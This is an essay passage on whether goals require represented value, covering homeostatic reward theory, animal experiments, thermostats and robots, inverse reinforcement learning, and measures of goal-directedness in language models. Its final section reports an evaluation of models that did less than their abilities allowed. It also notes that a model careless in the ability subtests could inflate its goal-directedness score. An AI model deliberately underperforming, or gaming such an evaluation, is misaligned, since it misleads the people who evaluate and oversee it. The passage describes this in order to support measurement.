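
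*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) proposes that a goal determines both which differences in the world matter and which outcomes are better, and that neither comes first. The paper draws on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we group things together because they serve the same purpose. If you want a drink, various objects count as cups because you could drink from any of them. Similarly, if you only want to walk to the park, all the routes there are equivalent. If you also want coffee, they fall into two groups, those that pass your favourite café and those that don't.

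Amir and colleagues give an interesting account of how goals affect what we notice, but they don't explain value. They define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over possible courses of experience, and ranking some above others already assumes value.

They recognise a problem with how we choose goals. If a goal determines what has value for us, we can't use that value to choose the goal, and if we appeal to a higher preference, we need another preference to justify that one. Their solution is to choose goals by how manageable they are. At the start of a chess game, checkmate is too far off to guide your moves, so developing your pieces and controlling the centre are better goals. This helps a player who already wants to win, but it can't explain why anyone should want to win at chess rather than count the squares on the board, which is more manageable.

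The circle is less of a problem if we consider it over time. Your current values lead you to adopt a goal, which then makes new things rewarding. Succeeding at the goal can make you value it more, so you are more likely to choose it again. Molinaro and Collins suggest that this may help explain habits and addiction. Carruthers can accept all of this, since he says that signs of progress towards a goal produce positive valence.

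But this process needs a starting point, so some outcomes must have value for a creature before it has adopted any goals. Satisfying bodily needs such as thirst is the obvious candidate. A creature therefore has goals in the first place because some outcomes already have value for it, and the goals it adopts then explain much of what it finds rewarding from day to day.

### The thermostat's set point

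A digital thermostat stores the number 20 and compares it with a reading from its sensor. If the reading is 18, it turns on the heating. The stored number seems to stand for an outcome and to steer the system towards it, as a goal representation does. The reading can even be wrong, for example if someone puts a candle under the sensor.

Castelfranchi's account makes this objection harder to avoid because he takes his model of goals from control theory, where a set point is the standard example. He distinguishes goal-driven actions from automatic ones that merely come with an expectation. When a driver brakes automatically, the situation triggers the action, and the driver expects the car to slow down. In a goal-driven action, the system first compares the goal with the world and then looks for something to do about the difference. A thermostat compares its set point with the temperature,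 so by this test it comes closer to having a goal than the driver does when braking automatically.

The thermostat does less well on Abel and Ho's tests. It can't combine its set point with new knowledge, so if someone opens a window, it keeps heating while the warm air escapes. Nor can it combine goals, such as keeping the room warm and saving fuel. It can't be given a devaluation test either, because only changing the set point could lower the value of a 20-degree room for the thermostat.

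The thermostat also probably doesn't value anything. It only switches the heating on or off. It doesn't use the gap between 18 and 20 to choose between outcomes or to learn which ones to seek, though the gap might look like a measure of how bad things are.

An engineer could add what a thermostat is missing, as in Dennett's example of one that gains more and more abilities. On the functional view of value, a controller that weighed comfort against the price of fuel and stopped heating when it detected an open window would come much closer to having a goal. To draw a sharp line between minds and heating systems, defenders of the representational view would have to require something more, such as feeling. Otherwise they have to accept a scale like Dennett's, but one based on what happens inside the system.

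### The six cases

The marble has no goal on this view, because nothing in it represents the bottom of the bowl. The thermostat has a very simple representation of an outcome but little or nothing that amounts to value.

The bacterium's response to rising and falling sugar might count as a primitive way of marking changes as better or worse. But the bacterium can climb the gradient without representing where it will end up or the state of having reached the sugar. Unless biologists find such a representation, its behaviour is goal-directed but it doesn't have a goal.

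Rats are the clearest case. If a rat stops pressing a lever for a food that has made it ill, before pressing the lever has delivered that food again, we have good evidence that it represents the food and that its actions depend on how much it values the food. This conclusion applies to particular actions, because the same rat may follow a well-learned route through one maze out of habit and search for water in the next because it wants a drink.

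AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning represents an outcome, but on its own the estimate is more like a belief than a value, since a spectator could use the same number to bet against the program. Winning looks like AlphaGo's goal because the program selects moves that raise the number. On a functional view of value, that is a fairly strong case for a goal. Schroeder's theory does not support that conclusion, because the program's networks had finished learning before the match and a win no longer produced a learning signal in them. If value has to be felt, there is no good reason to think that AlphaGo had any goal.

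The software agent's instructions describe the desired outcome, and the agent can combine this description with new information. If someone tells it that the test is obsolete, it will probably stop trying to make the test pass. This resembles the rat's behaviour after devaluation, but a person can act on an instruction without caring about the result. On the representational view, the agent has a goal only if something in the model represents a passing test as better than a failing one, and that representation helps determine what the agent does.

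## Does value come from homeostasis?

If some outcomes must have value for a creature before it adopts any goals, those that meet its bodily needs are natural candidates. An animal stays alive only while its temperature, blood sugar, hydration and other vital quantities remain within certain limits. Homeostasis keeps them there, and much of it is automatic. When blood sugar rises, for example, the pancreas releases insulin without the animal noticing.

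The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, in *Why Your Biology Runs on Feelings* (2018), argues that animals with complex nervous systems have a further mechanism, feeling. Feelings are mental experiences that "express a value". Pleasant ones go with a body in good condition and unpleasant ones with a body in bad condition. Thirst, for instance, is unpleasant, so a dangerous lack of water matters to the animal and it looks for a drink. On this view, value comes from the needs of a living body, and feelings are how some animals experience it. The needs are much older than the feelings, and Damasio suspects that organisms without nervous systems, which would include bacteria, defend and regulate themselves without feeling anything.

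Damasio calls the match between feelings and the body's condition a verified fact. The stress of sadness releases molecules that damage blood vessels and muscles, and physical illness can release a molecule that lowers mood. These examples show that feelings and the body affect each other, but the match is rough, since people enjoy food they don't need. Even a perfect match wouldn't explain how a need for sugar gives value to a particular piece of fruit.

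### Reward as a fall in drive

In machine learning, an engineer decides what to reward. A program that learns a video game receives its points through a special channel, but a wild animal that finds an apple gets only a taste, and has to work out what that taste is worth. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) calls this the "reward paradox". Psychologists have a related problem, because they often say that animals seek reward and then define reward as whatever animals seek.

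Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, avoid the circle by defining reward in terms of the body's stability, which physiologists can measure. They give each vital quantity *h* a set point *s*, and define *drive* as the body's overall distance from its set points:

drive = (|*s*₁ − *h*₁|ⁿ + |*s*₂ − *h*₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*)

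In words, we take each quantity's distance from its set point, raise it to the power *n*, add up the results and take the *m*th root. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers drive:

reward = drive before − drive after

Keramati and Gutkin don't fix *n* and *m*, but they need *n* to be larger than *m*, and *m* larger than 1, to fit what is known about animals. If we choose *n* = 4 and *m* = 3, and only one quantity is away from its set point, drive is the deficit raised to the power 4/3. Two units of food then have these values:

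| Deficit before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10.9 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0 (sated) | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

The same food is more valuable to a hungrier animal, and it has negative value to a sated one because eating it would push the body past its set point.

The formula also explains why one need can reduce the value of meeting another. If the animal with a food deficit of 6 is equally short of water, the two units of food are worth only about 2.2, because most of its drive remains after the meal. The formula explains caution too, since an animal with a deficit of 6 should prefer two units of food for certain, worth 4.6, to an even chance of four units or none, worth 4.2 on average. Keramati and Gutkin think this makes biological sense, since a rare but severe shortage may kill an animal that could survive many small ones.

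They prove that an animal that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points, provided that it discounts later rewards. Suppose that two animals start with a drive of 10 and end at 0. The first animal's drive falls to 4 and then to 0, so its rewards are 6 and 4. The second gets hungrier before it eats, so its drive rises to 14 and then falls to 0, and its rewards are −4 and 14. Both totals are 10, although the second animal came closer to starving. If the second reward is multiplied by 0.9, the totals are 9.6 and 8.6, so the first animal earns more.

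Keramati and Gutkin's conclusion that animals need to discount the future to stay healthy depends on their decision to reward *changes* in drive. An animal that was penalized at every moment in proportion to its drive would prefer the safer path without discounting. Their proof therefore shows that rewarding changes in drive can keep a body stable, but it is weaker as an explanation of why animals are impatient.

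The psychologist Clark Hull's drive theory, from the 1940s, had trouble explaining why animals act before they need anything. In one experiment, researchers gave rats a signal each day and then injected them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop shrank until it had largely disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animal learned to do the same, because warming up early kept its temperature closer to the set point over the whole day.

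### Value depends on an estimate

A meal takes a long time to change the blood, but animals find food rewarding as soon as they taste it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much the food will lower drive, and treats this estimate as the reward.

They support this with an experiment on thirsty animals that had learned to peck a green key for water. When the green key stopped working, a new yellow key delivered water either into the mouth or straight into the stomach. The animals switched to the yellow key only if the water came by mouth, because the taste made pecking worthwhile. But the total amount of water that reached the stomach, by either route, determined when their thirst ended and they stopped.

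So even if value comes from bodily needs, it depends on the brain's estimate of a benefit, which can be wrong. Animals seek out saccharin because its sweetness suggests calories that it doesn't contain. This would also explain the two dopamine signals in Grove and colleagues' thirsty mice. The signal during licking, which even the harmful salt solution produced, would reflect the estimate, and the later signal would let the brain correct it.

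Overeating is harder to explain as a mistaken estimate, because people often know that they have had enough. To model it, Keramati and Gutkin give very tasty food a bonus, *T*, that doesn't depend on how hungry the eater is. They show that in a simple version of the model, where drive is the square of the deficit, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by *T*/(2*K*), where *K* is the size of a portion. With a bonus of 4 and portions of 2 units, the eater behaves like someone whose body needs one more unit of food.

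This result is a weakness in the theory because, if we can redescribe enjoyment as a higher set point, we can't tell by watching people eat whether they are meeting a need or simply enjoy dessert. We need an independent way to find out what the body requires. Physiologists have one for water and salt, but it is far from clear that anyone has one for friendship or chess.

### Dopamine and prediction errors

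An animal also has to learn which actions lead to reward. In reinforcement learning, it does this with a *reward prediction error*, which in the simplest case is the reward it got minus the reward it expected. After each attempt it updates its expectation:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × error

Suppose a rat with a food deficit of 6 presses an unfamiliar lever and receives the two units worth 4.6. It expected nothing, so the error is 4.6. The learning rate is one half, so the rat now expects 2.3. If it is equally hungry the next day and presses the lever again, the error is 2.3, and its expectation rises to about 3.5. The error approaches zero as the rat learns what to expect. If the lever then stops working, the error becomes negative and the expectation falls.

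Many neuroscientists think that dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal this error. The neurons fire in a burst when food arrives unexpectedly. Once a sound reliably predicts the food, they fire in response to the sound instead. If the food then doesn't arrive, their firing rate briefly drops below normal.

Keramati and Gutkin's theory implies that the signal should depend on the state of the body, since the same food brings more reward to a hungrier animal. There is good evidence for such a connection. Ghrelin, a hormone that signals hunger, excites dopamine neurons, while leptin and insulin, which reflect the body's stores of fat and carbohydrate, inhibit them. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that dopamine neurons' response to the taste of salt depends on how much sodium the animal's body has. But when the researchers blocked dopamine receptors in the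 nucleus accumbens, an area involved in motivation that receives much of this dopamine, the animals' appetite for salt didn't change. Dopamine neurons can therefore respond to a need even when the animal can act on it without that pathway.

### When a disgusting taste becomes attractive

Prediction errors make value depend on experience. If a cue has always led to something nasty, an animal that has learned only how good or bad the cue is should keep avoiding it until it has a better experience. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this on 12 rats.

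A metal lever slid into the rats' cage as a sound played, and a tube then squirted a 9% salt solution into their mouths. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats found it disgusting. A second lever, with a different sound, came before sugar water, and nothing followed the third. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

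The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that made their bodies react as if short of sodium, a state they had never experienced. The next day the rats saw the levers again, but this time no salt or sugar followed. The first time the salt lever appeared, they went to it and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day, although strong salt had always tasted disgusting to them. Their behaviour towards the other two levers hardly changed. When their sodium levels had returned to normal, the salt lever lost most of its attraction.

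The rats needed no new experience of salt. They had already learned that the lever predicted salt, and that prediction became valuable when their bodies lacked sodium. A version of Keramati and Gutkin's theory can explain the result if the animal remembers what a cue predicts and recalculates its value. In our example, the same two units are worth −2.5 to an animal at its set point and 4.6 to one with a deficit of 6.

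Robinson and Berridge explain the change with the model from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). In this model, the brain adds the logarithm of a factor, κ, which depends on the body's state, to the cue's learned value. If the learned value is −2 and κ is 1, the logarithm is 0 and the cue remains repulsive. If κ rises to 100, the logarithm is about 4.6, so the cue's value rises to about 2.6 and it becomes attractive. Multiplying −2 by a positive number could change how repulsive the cue is, but could not make it attractive. The sugar lever became no more attractive, so κ must reflect a particular need and not just general excitement.

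This is strong evidence that a bodily need can give something value without any experience of the need being met. The rats had never been short of sodium, so they must have inherited the connection between a shortage and the taste of salt.

It is less clear that the rats had acquired a goal. They chewed a piece of metal, though chewing it had never gotten them salt. Robinson and Berridge mention earlier experiments in which rats had learned to perform an action for salt. When those rats became short of sodium, they didn't choose the action until they had tasted salt in that state. In other experiments, rats did press more on a lever they associated with salt. A need can evidently change how attractive a cue is before the animal works out which action is worth taking.

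### Wanting without liking

Robinson and Berridge distinguish "wanting", the pull that a reward or a cue exerts on an animal, from "liking", the pleasure of getting the reward. They judge "liking" by the animal's reactions to a taste. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws after sugar water, and gape and shake their heads after something disgusting. They put both words in quotation marks as a reminder that neither has to be conscious.

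The salt experiment separates wanting from remembered liking, since the rats had only bad memories of salt. It separates wanting from present liking less cleanly, because over 80% of the rats also showed signs of liking, licking their paws or sticking out their tongues, when they saw the salt lever and before any salt arrived.

Experiments that change dopamine levels give better evidence. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (2015), rats with more dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet food and work harder for it, and blocking dopamine has the opposite effect. Neither change reliably affects how much the rats seem to like the food. Berridge and Robinson had already concluded in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998) that dopamine makes animals want rewards but produces neither pleasure nor learning.

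They may have overstated their case about learning. Grove and colleagues found that mice needed their dopamine neurons to learn which fluid rehydrated them better. Dopamine could well contribute both to wanting and to learning what to want. But there is good evidence that it isn't simply a pleasure signal, which matters for anyone who thinks a goal depends on valence.

Suppose somebody craves a drug they no longer enjoy, and crosses the city to buy it. Getting the drug is clearly one of their goals. If valence is liking, this goal has little or no positive valence, so valence can't be what makes an outcome a goal. If valence is wanting, the goal has plenty of positive valence, but it no longer follows that the person represents the drug as good. An evaluativist such as Carruthers would probably identify valence with liking, and would then have to allow some goals that don't depend on valence.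 An account that combines the two could say that liking normally teaches us what to want, and that in addiction the wanting continues without the liking.

Damasio's view has a similar gap. If feelings express the value of things to the body, and wanting can grow while pleasure stays the same or fades, then feelings explain only part of what motivates an animal.

### Goals as expectations about the body

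Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015) do not use the concept of reward in *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*. According to *active inference*, the brain constantly predicts sensory input from outside and inside the body. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can change the prediction, which is perception, or change the world to fit it, which is action. A goal is an expectation that the animal acts to fulfil. A hungry animal, in this sense, expects to have food, and it reduces the prediction error by finding some.

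The simplest case is a reflex that regulates the body. The brain predicts a certain internal temperature, which serves as the set point, and the animal sweats until the signals from its body match the prediction.

Eating is harder to control in this way, because blood sugar may not rise until minutes or hours after a meal, when the animal has done many other things. Pezzulo and colleagues think that the brain solves this problem by learning what usually leads to what. If it has learned that a burger in the mouth means more sugar in the blood later, it can aim for the burger. The animal needs to control its blood sugar, and it does so indirectly by controlling whether it eats.

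Prediction explains how a goal can differ from a present need. Animals normally eat well before their blood sugar becomes dangerously low. Someone about to climb a mountain packs lunch after a large breakfast. Their body needs no food yet, but they have the goal of eating on the mountain because they expect the climb to use up their energy.

Keramati and Gutkin relate their theory to this one by suggesting that the probability of finding an animal in a given bodily state is proportional to e^(−drive). Under that assumption, lowering drive is the same as avoiding surprise. In the earlier example, a deficit of 6 gives a drive of 10.9 and a deficit of 4 gives 6.3, so the second state is about 95 times as probable as the first. Two units of food therefore take the animal to a much less surprising state, and the reward of 4.6 is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

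What we expect is often different from what we want. Somebody lost in a desert expects to be thirsty tomorrow but still wants water. An animal that had starved all its life would have good reason to expect hunger, but it would still look for food. Active inference therefore has to say that some expectations don't adjust to experience in the usual way. Pezzulo and colleagues say these expectations encode the value that states have had in evolution. That is a reasonable answer, but it means probability alone doesn't explain value. Expecting food counts as a goal because the animal's ancestors survived by eating, and because the animal acts on the expectation instead of giving it up.

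### A model with social needs

Some people act against their bodily needs for the sake of something else. In 1943 Noor Inayat Khan, a British wireless operator in occupied Paris, refused an offer of rescue after the Germans broke up her network. She kept its last radio link working and was later shot at Dachau. Verschure (2026) begins *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* with her decision and asks what kind of system could make it.

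His answer is a version of Distributed Adaptive Control, a model of the brain that he and others have also built into robots. It still bases value on needs, but it includes social needs as well as physical ones. Each need has a set point, and the system estimates how much a possible plan would reduce each need. It combines these estimates into one score for approach and another for avoidance. The difference between the scores is the net drive towards the plan, and the smaller score measures the conflict. A plan that scores 0.7 for approach and 0.5 for avoidance has the same net drive as one that scores 0.2 and 0, but it involves more conflict, so the system needs more evidence before committing to it.

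This model separates goals from value. When the system reaches a goal, it stores the sequence of events that led to it and how valuable the result was. It later chooses among these stored outcomes based on its needs, its abilities and what the situation allows. It can therefore represent a plan as very valuable but still far from its goal, which it couldn't do with a single reward number.

Physical needs always count, but social ones can outweigh them, so the model allows for a decision like Khan's. It may not explain her decision, though, because we can measure how far somebody's temperature is from 37 degrees but have no such measure for loyalty. If we infer that she had a large social deficit only from the fact that she stayed, the deficit doesn't explain why she stayed.

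Verschure proposes a test of whether a drive comes from a need. If it does, the drive should disappear when the deficit is gone and come back when the deficit returns, whatever reward the system gets.

### Goals that meet no bodily need

Curiosity fits this test quite well. A kitten that has chased string for an hour may lose interest, then start again after a dull afternoon, much as it gets hungry again after a meal. But people often become more curious about a subject as they learn about it, whereas eating makes them less hungry. And even if curiosity always faded when satisfied, the amount of novelty in an animal's day isn't a vital quantity like blood sugar. Chasing string uses energy and meets no present need of the kitten's body, although the practice may help it catch food when it is older.

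Keramati and Gutkin accept that their theory applies only to rewards with an underlying regulatory system. They describe novelty and social rewards as a key challenge for future work.

Care for offspring is a more serious problem. A hungry bird that carries food to its chicks does not reduce its own deficit. Relief from the distress of hearing the chicks cry would not explain why the parent feeds them, since flying out of earshot would bring the same relief with less effort. The care makes sense because the chicks carry the parent's genes. Keramati and Gutkin recognise that survival is itself a means to reproduction, and that parents sometimes sacrifice their own survival for it. So natural selection can make an outcome valuable to an animal even when it is bad for that animal's body.

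Even natural selection doesn't explain the particular goals of invented games. People had no need for golf itself before it was invented. Playing may satisfy a need for company or exercise, but a walk with friends would satisfy both, and neither need explains why a golfer wants the ball in the current hole rather than the previous one.

Juechems and Summerfield try to bring such goals into the theory by suggesting that people learn new set points. A student who decides to become a lawyer acquires one, and then values whatever brings her closer to it, such as passing an exam. They cite evidence that taxi drivers tend to go home once they have earned a certain amount, even on busy days, when they could earn more by continuing. This looks more like reaching a set point than maximising reward.

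Juechems and colleagues tested the idea by having people run a virtual zoo. On each turn, participants chose between offers of lions and elephants. Their earnings depended on how many they had of the scarcer animal, so someone with two lions and six elephants earned two units. Participants considered both the size of each offer and which animal they were short of, and activity in part of the frontal lobe tracked how far each choice restored the balance.

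The brain activity is interesting, but the choices are weak evidence for set points, because the rules paid people to keep the numbers equal. Anyone who wanted to earn as much as possible would have chosen the same way. Another study that Juechems and Summerfield describe avoids this problem. In a series of gambles, brain activity tracked how much people had won so far, even though this made no difference to which gamble was best. This suggests that the brain tracks such totals even when people aren't paid to keep track, but it doesn't show that people had a target for them.

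They don't claim that set points explain everything. They accept that people sometimes do things simply because they like them, such as buying shoes on impulse or taking another bite of dessert when already full.

A learned set point also differs from a bodily one. If the student changes her mind about the law, her set point changes and nothing has gone wrong, but she can't decide that her body needs less water. The theory also doesn't explain why she adopted the goal.

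### Where value began and what it is

Value may have begun with homeostasis without consisting in it now. Similarly, a salary does not consist of salt, although Robinson and Berridge say the word comes from the Latin for salt because Roman soldiers received money to buy it.

The claim about origins is plausible. Creatures regulated their bodies long before any of them had brains. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* (Farnsworth, 2018) treats homeostasis as the first of five stages in the evolution of autonomy. The ability to choose between actions came later. Hunger hormones affect dopamine neurons, and rats inherit a response to a lack of sodium, as we would expect if the mechanisms that assign value evolved to serve bodily needs.

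But this evidence comes from living mammals, so it shows how bodily needs affect value today and supports the historical claim only indirectly. Homeostasis is also not the only possible source of value. Natural selection favours a stable body because it helps an animal leave descendants, and it can favour caring for those descendants just as directly. For an animal that raises its young, their welfare may have been valuable from the start, without deriving its value from the parent's needs.

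The claim that value *consists* in meeting bodily needs is much harder to defend. The hungry parent bird values feeding its chicks and the golfer values finishing the hole, but neither activity helps regulate their own bodies' vital quantities. A defender could call these needs too, but that removes the counterexamples only by counting anything a creature values as a need.

We could remove the body from the theory and say that to value something is to treat it as reducing the distance to some set point. The formula would then apply to a thermostat, which has a drive of 2.5 in a room two degrees too cold and gets a reward of 2.5 when the room warms to the set point. Hardly anyone would say that the thermostat values warmth, but the example doesn't show why, because the thermostat neither maintains itself nor uses the number to learn or choose. If valuing requires self-maintenance, only something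 that can do well or badly as a living body does can value anything, whereas a machine that can't could still value things if all that matters is how it uses the number.

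## Can behaviour alone show that a system has a goal?

To find out whether a rat presses a lever to get food, experimenters spoil the food and watch what the rat does. They can infer something about what is in the rat's brain without looking inside it, because they already know a good deal about how rats learn. Observers of an unfamiliar machine know less about how it works, and behaviour that fits a goal very well may have another explanation.

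### A robot that shoots at blue

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), Scott Alexander imagines a robot with a camera and a laser. It rolls forward, sweeps the camera around, and measures the colour of what the camera picks up. If there is enough blue, it fires the laser at the blue area. Anyone who watched it for a while would conclude that its goal was to rid the world of blue objects.

Suppose the robot enters a room where a grey projector produces a blue hologram. Destroying the projector would get rid of the blue, but the robot fires through the hologram instead, however often it enters the room. If somebody puts a colour-inverting lens over its camera, the robot doesn't resist, and from then on it shoots at yellow things. In Alexander's view, saying that its goal is to remove whatever looks blue to its camera, except for holograms, is like overfitting a curve. He thinks the robot only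 runs its program, which makes it "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

The hologram test is also behavioural, like rearranging the lines in front of a *Portia* spider, so in this case further behavioural evidence corrected the mistake.

Wei Dai, a commenter on Alexander's post, suggested a harder case in which a different robot behaves the same way. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and prefers fewer blue cells. It would fire through the hologram too, because its model is wrong. Unlike Alexander's robot, this one chooses actions for their predicted results, but if the two behave alike in every situation, no behavioural test can distinguish them.

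For Dennett, there would then be nothing more to find out, and we should attribute the same goal to both robots. On the representational view, only Wei Dai's robot has a goal representation, so even a complete record of behaviour would not show whether a robot has a goal. In practice nobody has a complete record, so observers who hold either view have to work out which goals fit what they have seen so far and what would rule some of them out.

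### Many rewards for one policy

Computer scientists call this task *inverse reinforcement learning*. It involves taking a policy, assuming the policy is the best one for some reward, and looking for that reward.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives three reasons why behaviour never identifies a unique reward function. A reward that is the same in every state fits any behaviour, because it makes all policies equally good. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number or adding the same amount to each doesn't change the agent's choices, as with a utility function. And the agent's surroundings may never give it a chance to reveal some of its preferences.

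A corridor with three squares in a row, A, B and C, is enough to show all of this. At each step a rat can stay where it is or move to the next square, and it gets the reward of the square it ends up in. Each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as it would have one step earlier. We see the rat walk from A to C and stay there. Here are five sets of rewards that it might have:

| Rewards at A, B, C | Total for staying at A | Total for going to C | If a wall blocks the way to C |
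|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 9 | No preference between A and B |
| 10, 10, 20 | 100 | 190 | No preference between A and B |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0 | 9.5 | Goes to B |
| 0.5, 0, 1 | 5 | 9 | Stays at A |
| 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 10 | No preference between A and B |

With rewards of 0, 0 and 1, for example, the rat gets 0 when it reaches B and 1 at every later step, so its discounted total is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9.

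Under all five sets of rewards for A, B and C, the rat can do no better than go to C. The rewards 10, 10, 20 are just 0, 0, 1 multiplied by ten with ten added, so rats with these rewards would behave alike anywhere. But a rat with rewards 0, 0.5, 1 prefers B to A, while a rat with rewards 0.5, 0, 1 prefers A to B. Watching the rat walk to C can't reveal this difference, but walling off C will, because the rat then has to choose between A and B.

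### What experiments can recover

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can arrange the agent's surroundings in any way can work out its rewards to any precision, apart from the choice of scale. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there permanently and a gamble between the best state and the worst.

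Suppose C is worth 1 to the rat, A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.6. The rat will choose B over a 50% chance of C, but it will choose a 75% chance of C over B, so B is worth between 0.5 and 0.75. Each further gamble halves this range, and ten gambles narrow it to a width of about 0.001. The experimenter can test all the states at the same time, so the number of experiments grows slowly with the number of states.

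Real experimenters have much less control, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. The estimates were more accurate when the experimenter used a series of well-chosen mazes.

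These results depend on strong assumptions: the agent always does what is best for it, its rewards stay the same when the maze changes, and the experimenter has divided the world into the right states. For example, if the experimenter assigns rewards only to squares of the maze, no arrangement of walls will show whether a rat wants a particular piece of cheese or any piece.

No series of experiments can rule out a constant reward either, because a rat that cared about nothing might happen to walk to C every time. Nobody would believe this of a real rat, because the coincidence would be too great. Xu and Rivera (2024) base a measure on this reasoning in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They test whether an agent's policy looks like the product of pursuing some reward or like a random choice, without trying to identify the reward.

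In one study, researchers generated thousands of small artificial worlds, each with ten states and four actions. For half of them, they chose rewards at random and calculated the best policy. For the other half, they picked a policy at random. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. If it gives a policy an 80% probability of being the best one for some reward, the policy's score is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state. High-scoring policies did so less often and kept more states within reach. A system whose only goal was to stay where it was might therefore get a low score even if it pursued that goal perfectly.

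Xu and Rivera also tried the idea on a language model, Llama-2-7B, using its internal activations instead of its behaviour. They trained some copies of the model to predict a single random token in each text and others to predict every token, as stand-ins for rare and frequent rewards. A classifier that learned to tell the copies apart on one set of maths problems also worked on copies trained on another set. The training therefore left a recognisable trace in the activations, but this does not show that any of the copies had a goal.

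### The same goal with different beliefs

An agent's behaviour depends on its beliefs as well as its goals. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an agent that does whatever is best according to its model of the world. They assume that the model is right about the effects of each decision in the environment where the agent learned, and ask what we can infer from its behaviour there about how it will behave elsewhere.

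In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, X and Y, for five equally common types of patient. X helps three of the types and Y helps two, so the system prescribes X. Two of the five types have a certain level of blood pressure. If every patient now takes another drug that fixes their blood pressure at that level, will the system still prescribe X?

Which treatment the system would choose depends on its model, and Bellot and colleagues describe two models that fit all the data it has. In one, X would now help 80% of patients and Y only 20%. In the other, X would help 40% and Y would help 80%. Both are possible because nobody has seen how the other three types of patient respond at this blood pressure. The system would make opposite choices under the two models, even though its goal and past behaviour are the same in both cases.

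We can still calculate how far apart the possibilities are. The advantage of X over Y, as the system sees it, must be at least

(share of patients with this blood pressure who recover on X) + (share with this blood pressure who don't recover on Y) − 1

which is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. A similar calculation shows that it is at most 0.8. The range includes zero, so we can't rule out either treatment. If most patients had already had this blood pressure, the two shares might have been 0.8 and 0.7. The advantage of X would then be at least 0.5, and we could be sure that the system wouldn't choose Y.

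Behaviour supports predictions about new situations that are enough like the old ones. Watching the agent in several environments also narrows the range of decisions it might make in a new one. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if we know only that something has changed, and not how, past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision. They also prove that past behaviour can't show whether a system means to be fair, in the sense that it would expect the same result for a person if that person had belonged to another group.

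In these calculations, the observer knows what the system is trying to achieve. If the system instead has a different goal that tended to be met when patients recovered, and we don't know how the two goals are related, we can't predict its choice at all. If we know that its own goal is met in at least 90% of the cases where a patient recovers, we can again limit the advantage of X, though its lowest possible value falls from −0.4 to −0.64. We have to learn how the two goals are related from something other than the record of the system's choices.

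### Failing and not trying

A system may miss a goal because it can't reach it or because it isn't really trying. The maximum-entropy measure doesn't separate the two, so a clumsy mouse that is desperate for cheese can score the same as a skilful mouse that hardly cares. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate them by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved:

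goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Towers built from two randomly chosen blocks average 15 centimetres. If the model's abilities would let it average 18 but its towers average only 17, it scores 2/3, because it gains 2 of the 3 centimetres it could have gained over random choice. A model that is bad at measuring blocks can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

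To estimate a model's abilities, the researchers tested parts of the task separately. In the tower task, the model can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading is typically off by about 10%. In a separate test, it only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers added the model's errors from this test to the true heights of the blocks in the tower task, then worked out which two blocks a model with those errors would have picked.

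In another task, the model knew the blocks' heights and had to divide them into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a harder version, it had to build the towers step by step while one action in five went wrong and passages from Wikipedia interrupted it. The last task combined all the earlier tasks, so the model also had to measure the blocks.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most didn't fully use their abilities, especially when gathering information. Every model measured each block fewer times when it was building something than when it only had to find the block's height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full scores.

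The models may have done worse on the full task only because it involved a longer conversation. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time in a single conversation, and the models generally did better than on the full task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" also helped a little, while telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about a model.

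These models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones, but the method can still be used to detect when a system is doing less than it could. It only works if the model tries hard in the small tests. A model that was as careless in those tests as in the full task would seem less able than it is, so it would get a high score on the full task.

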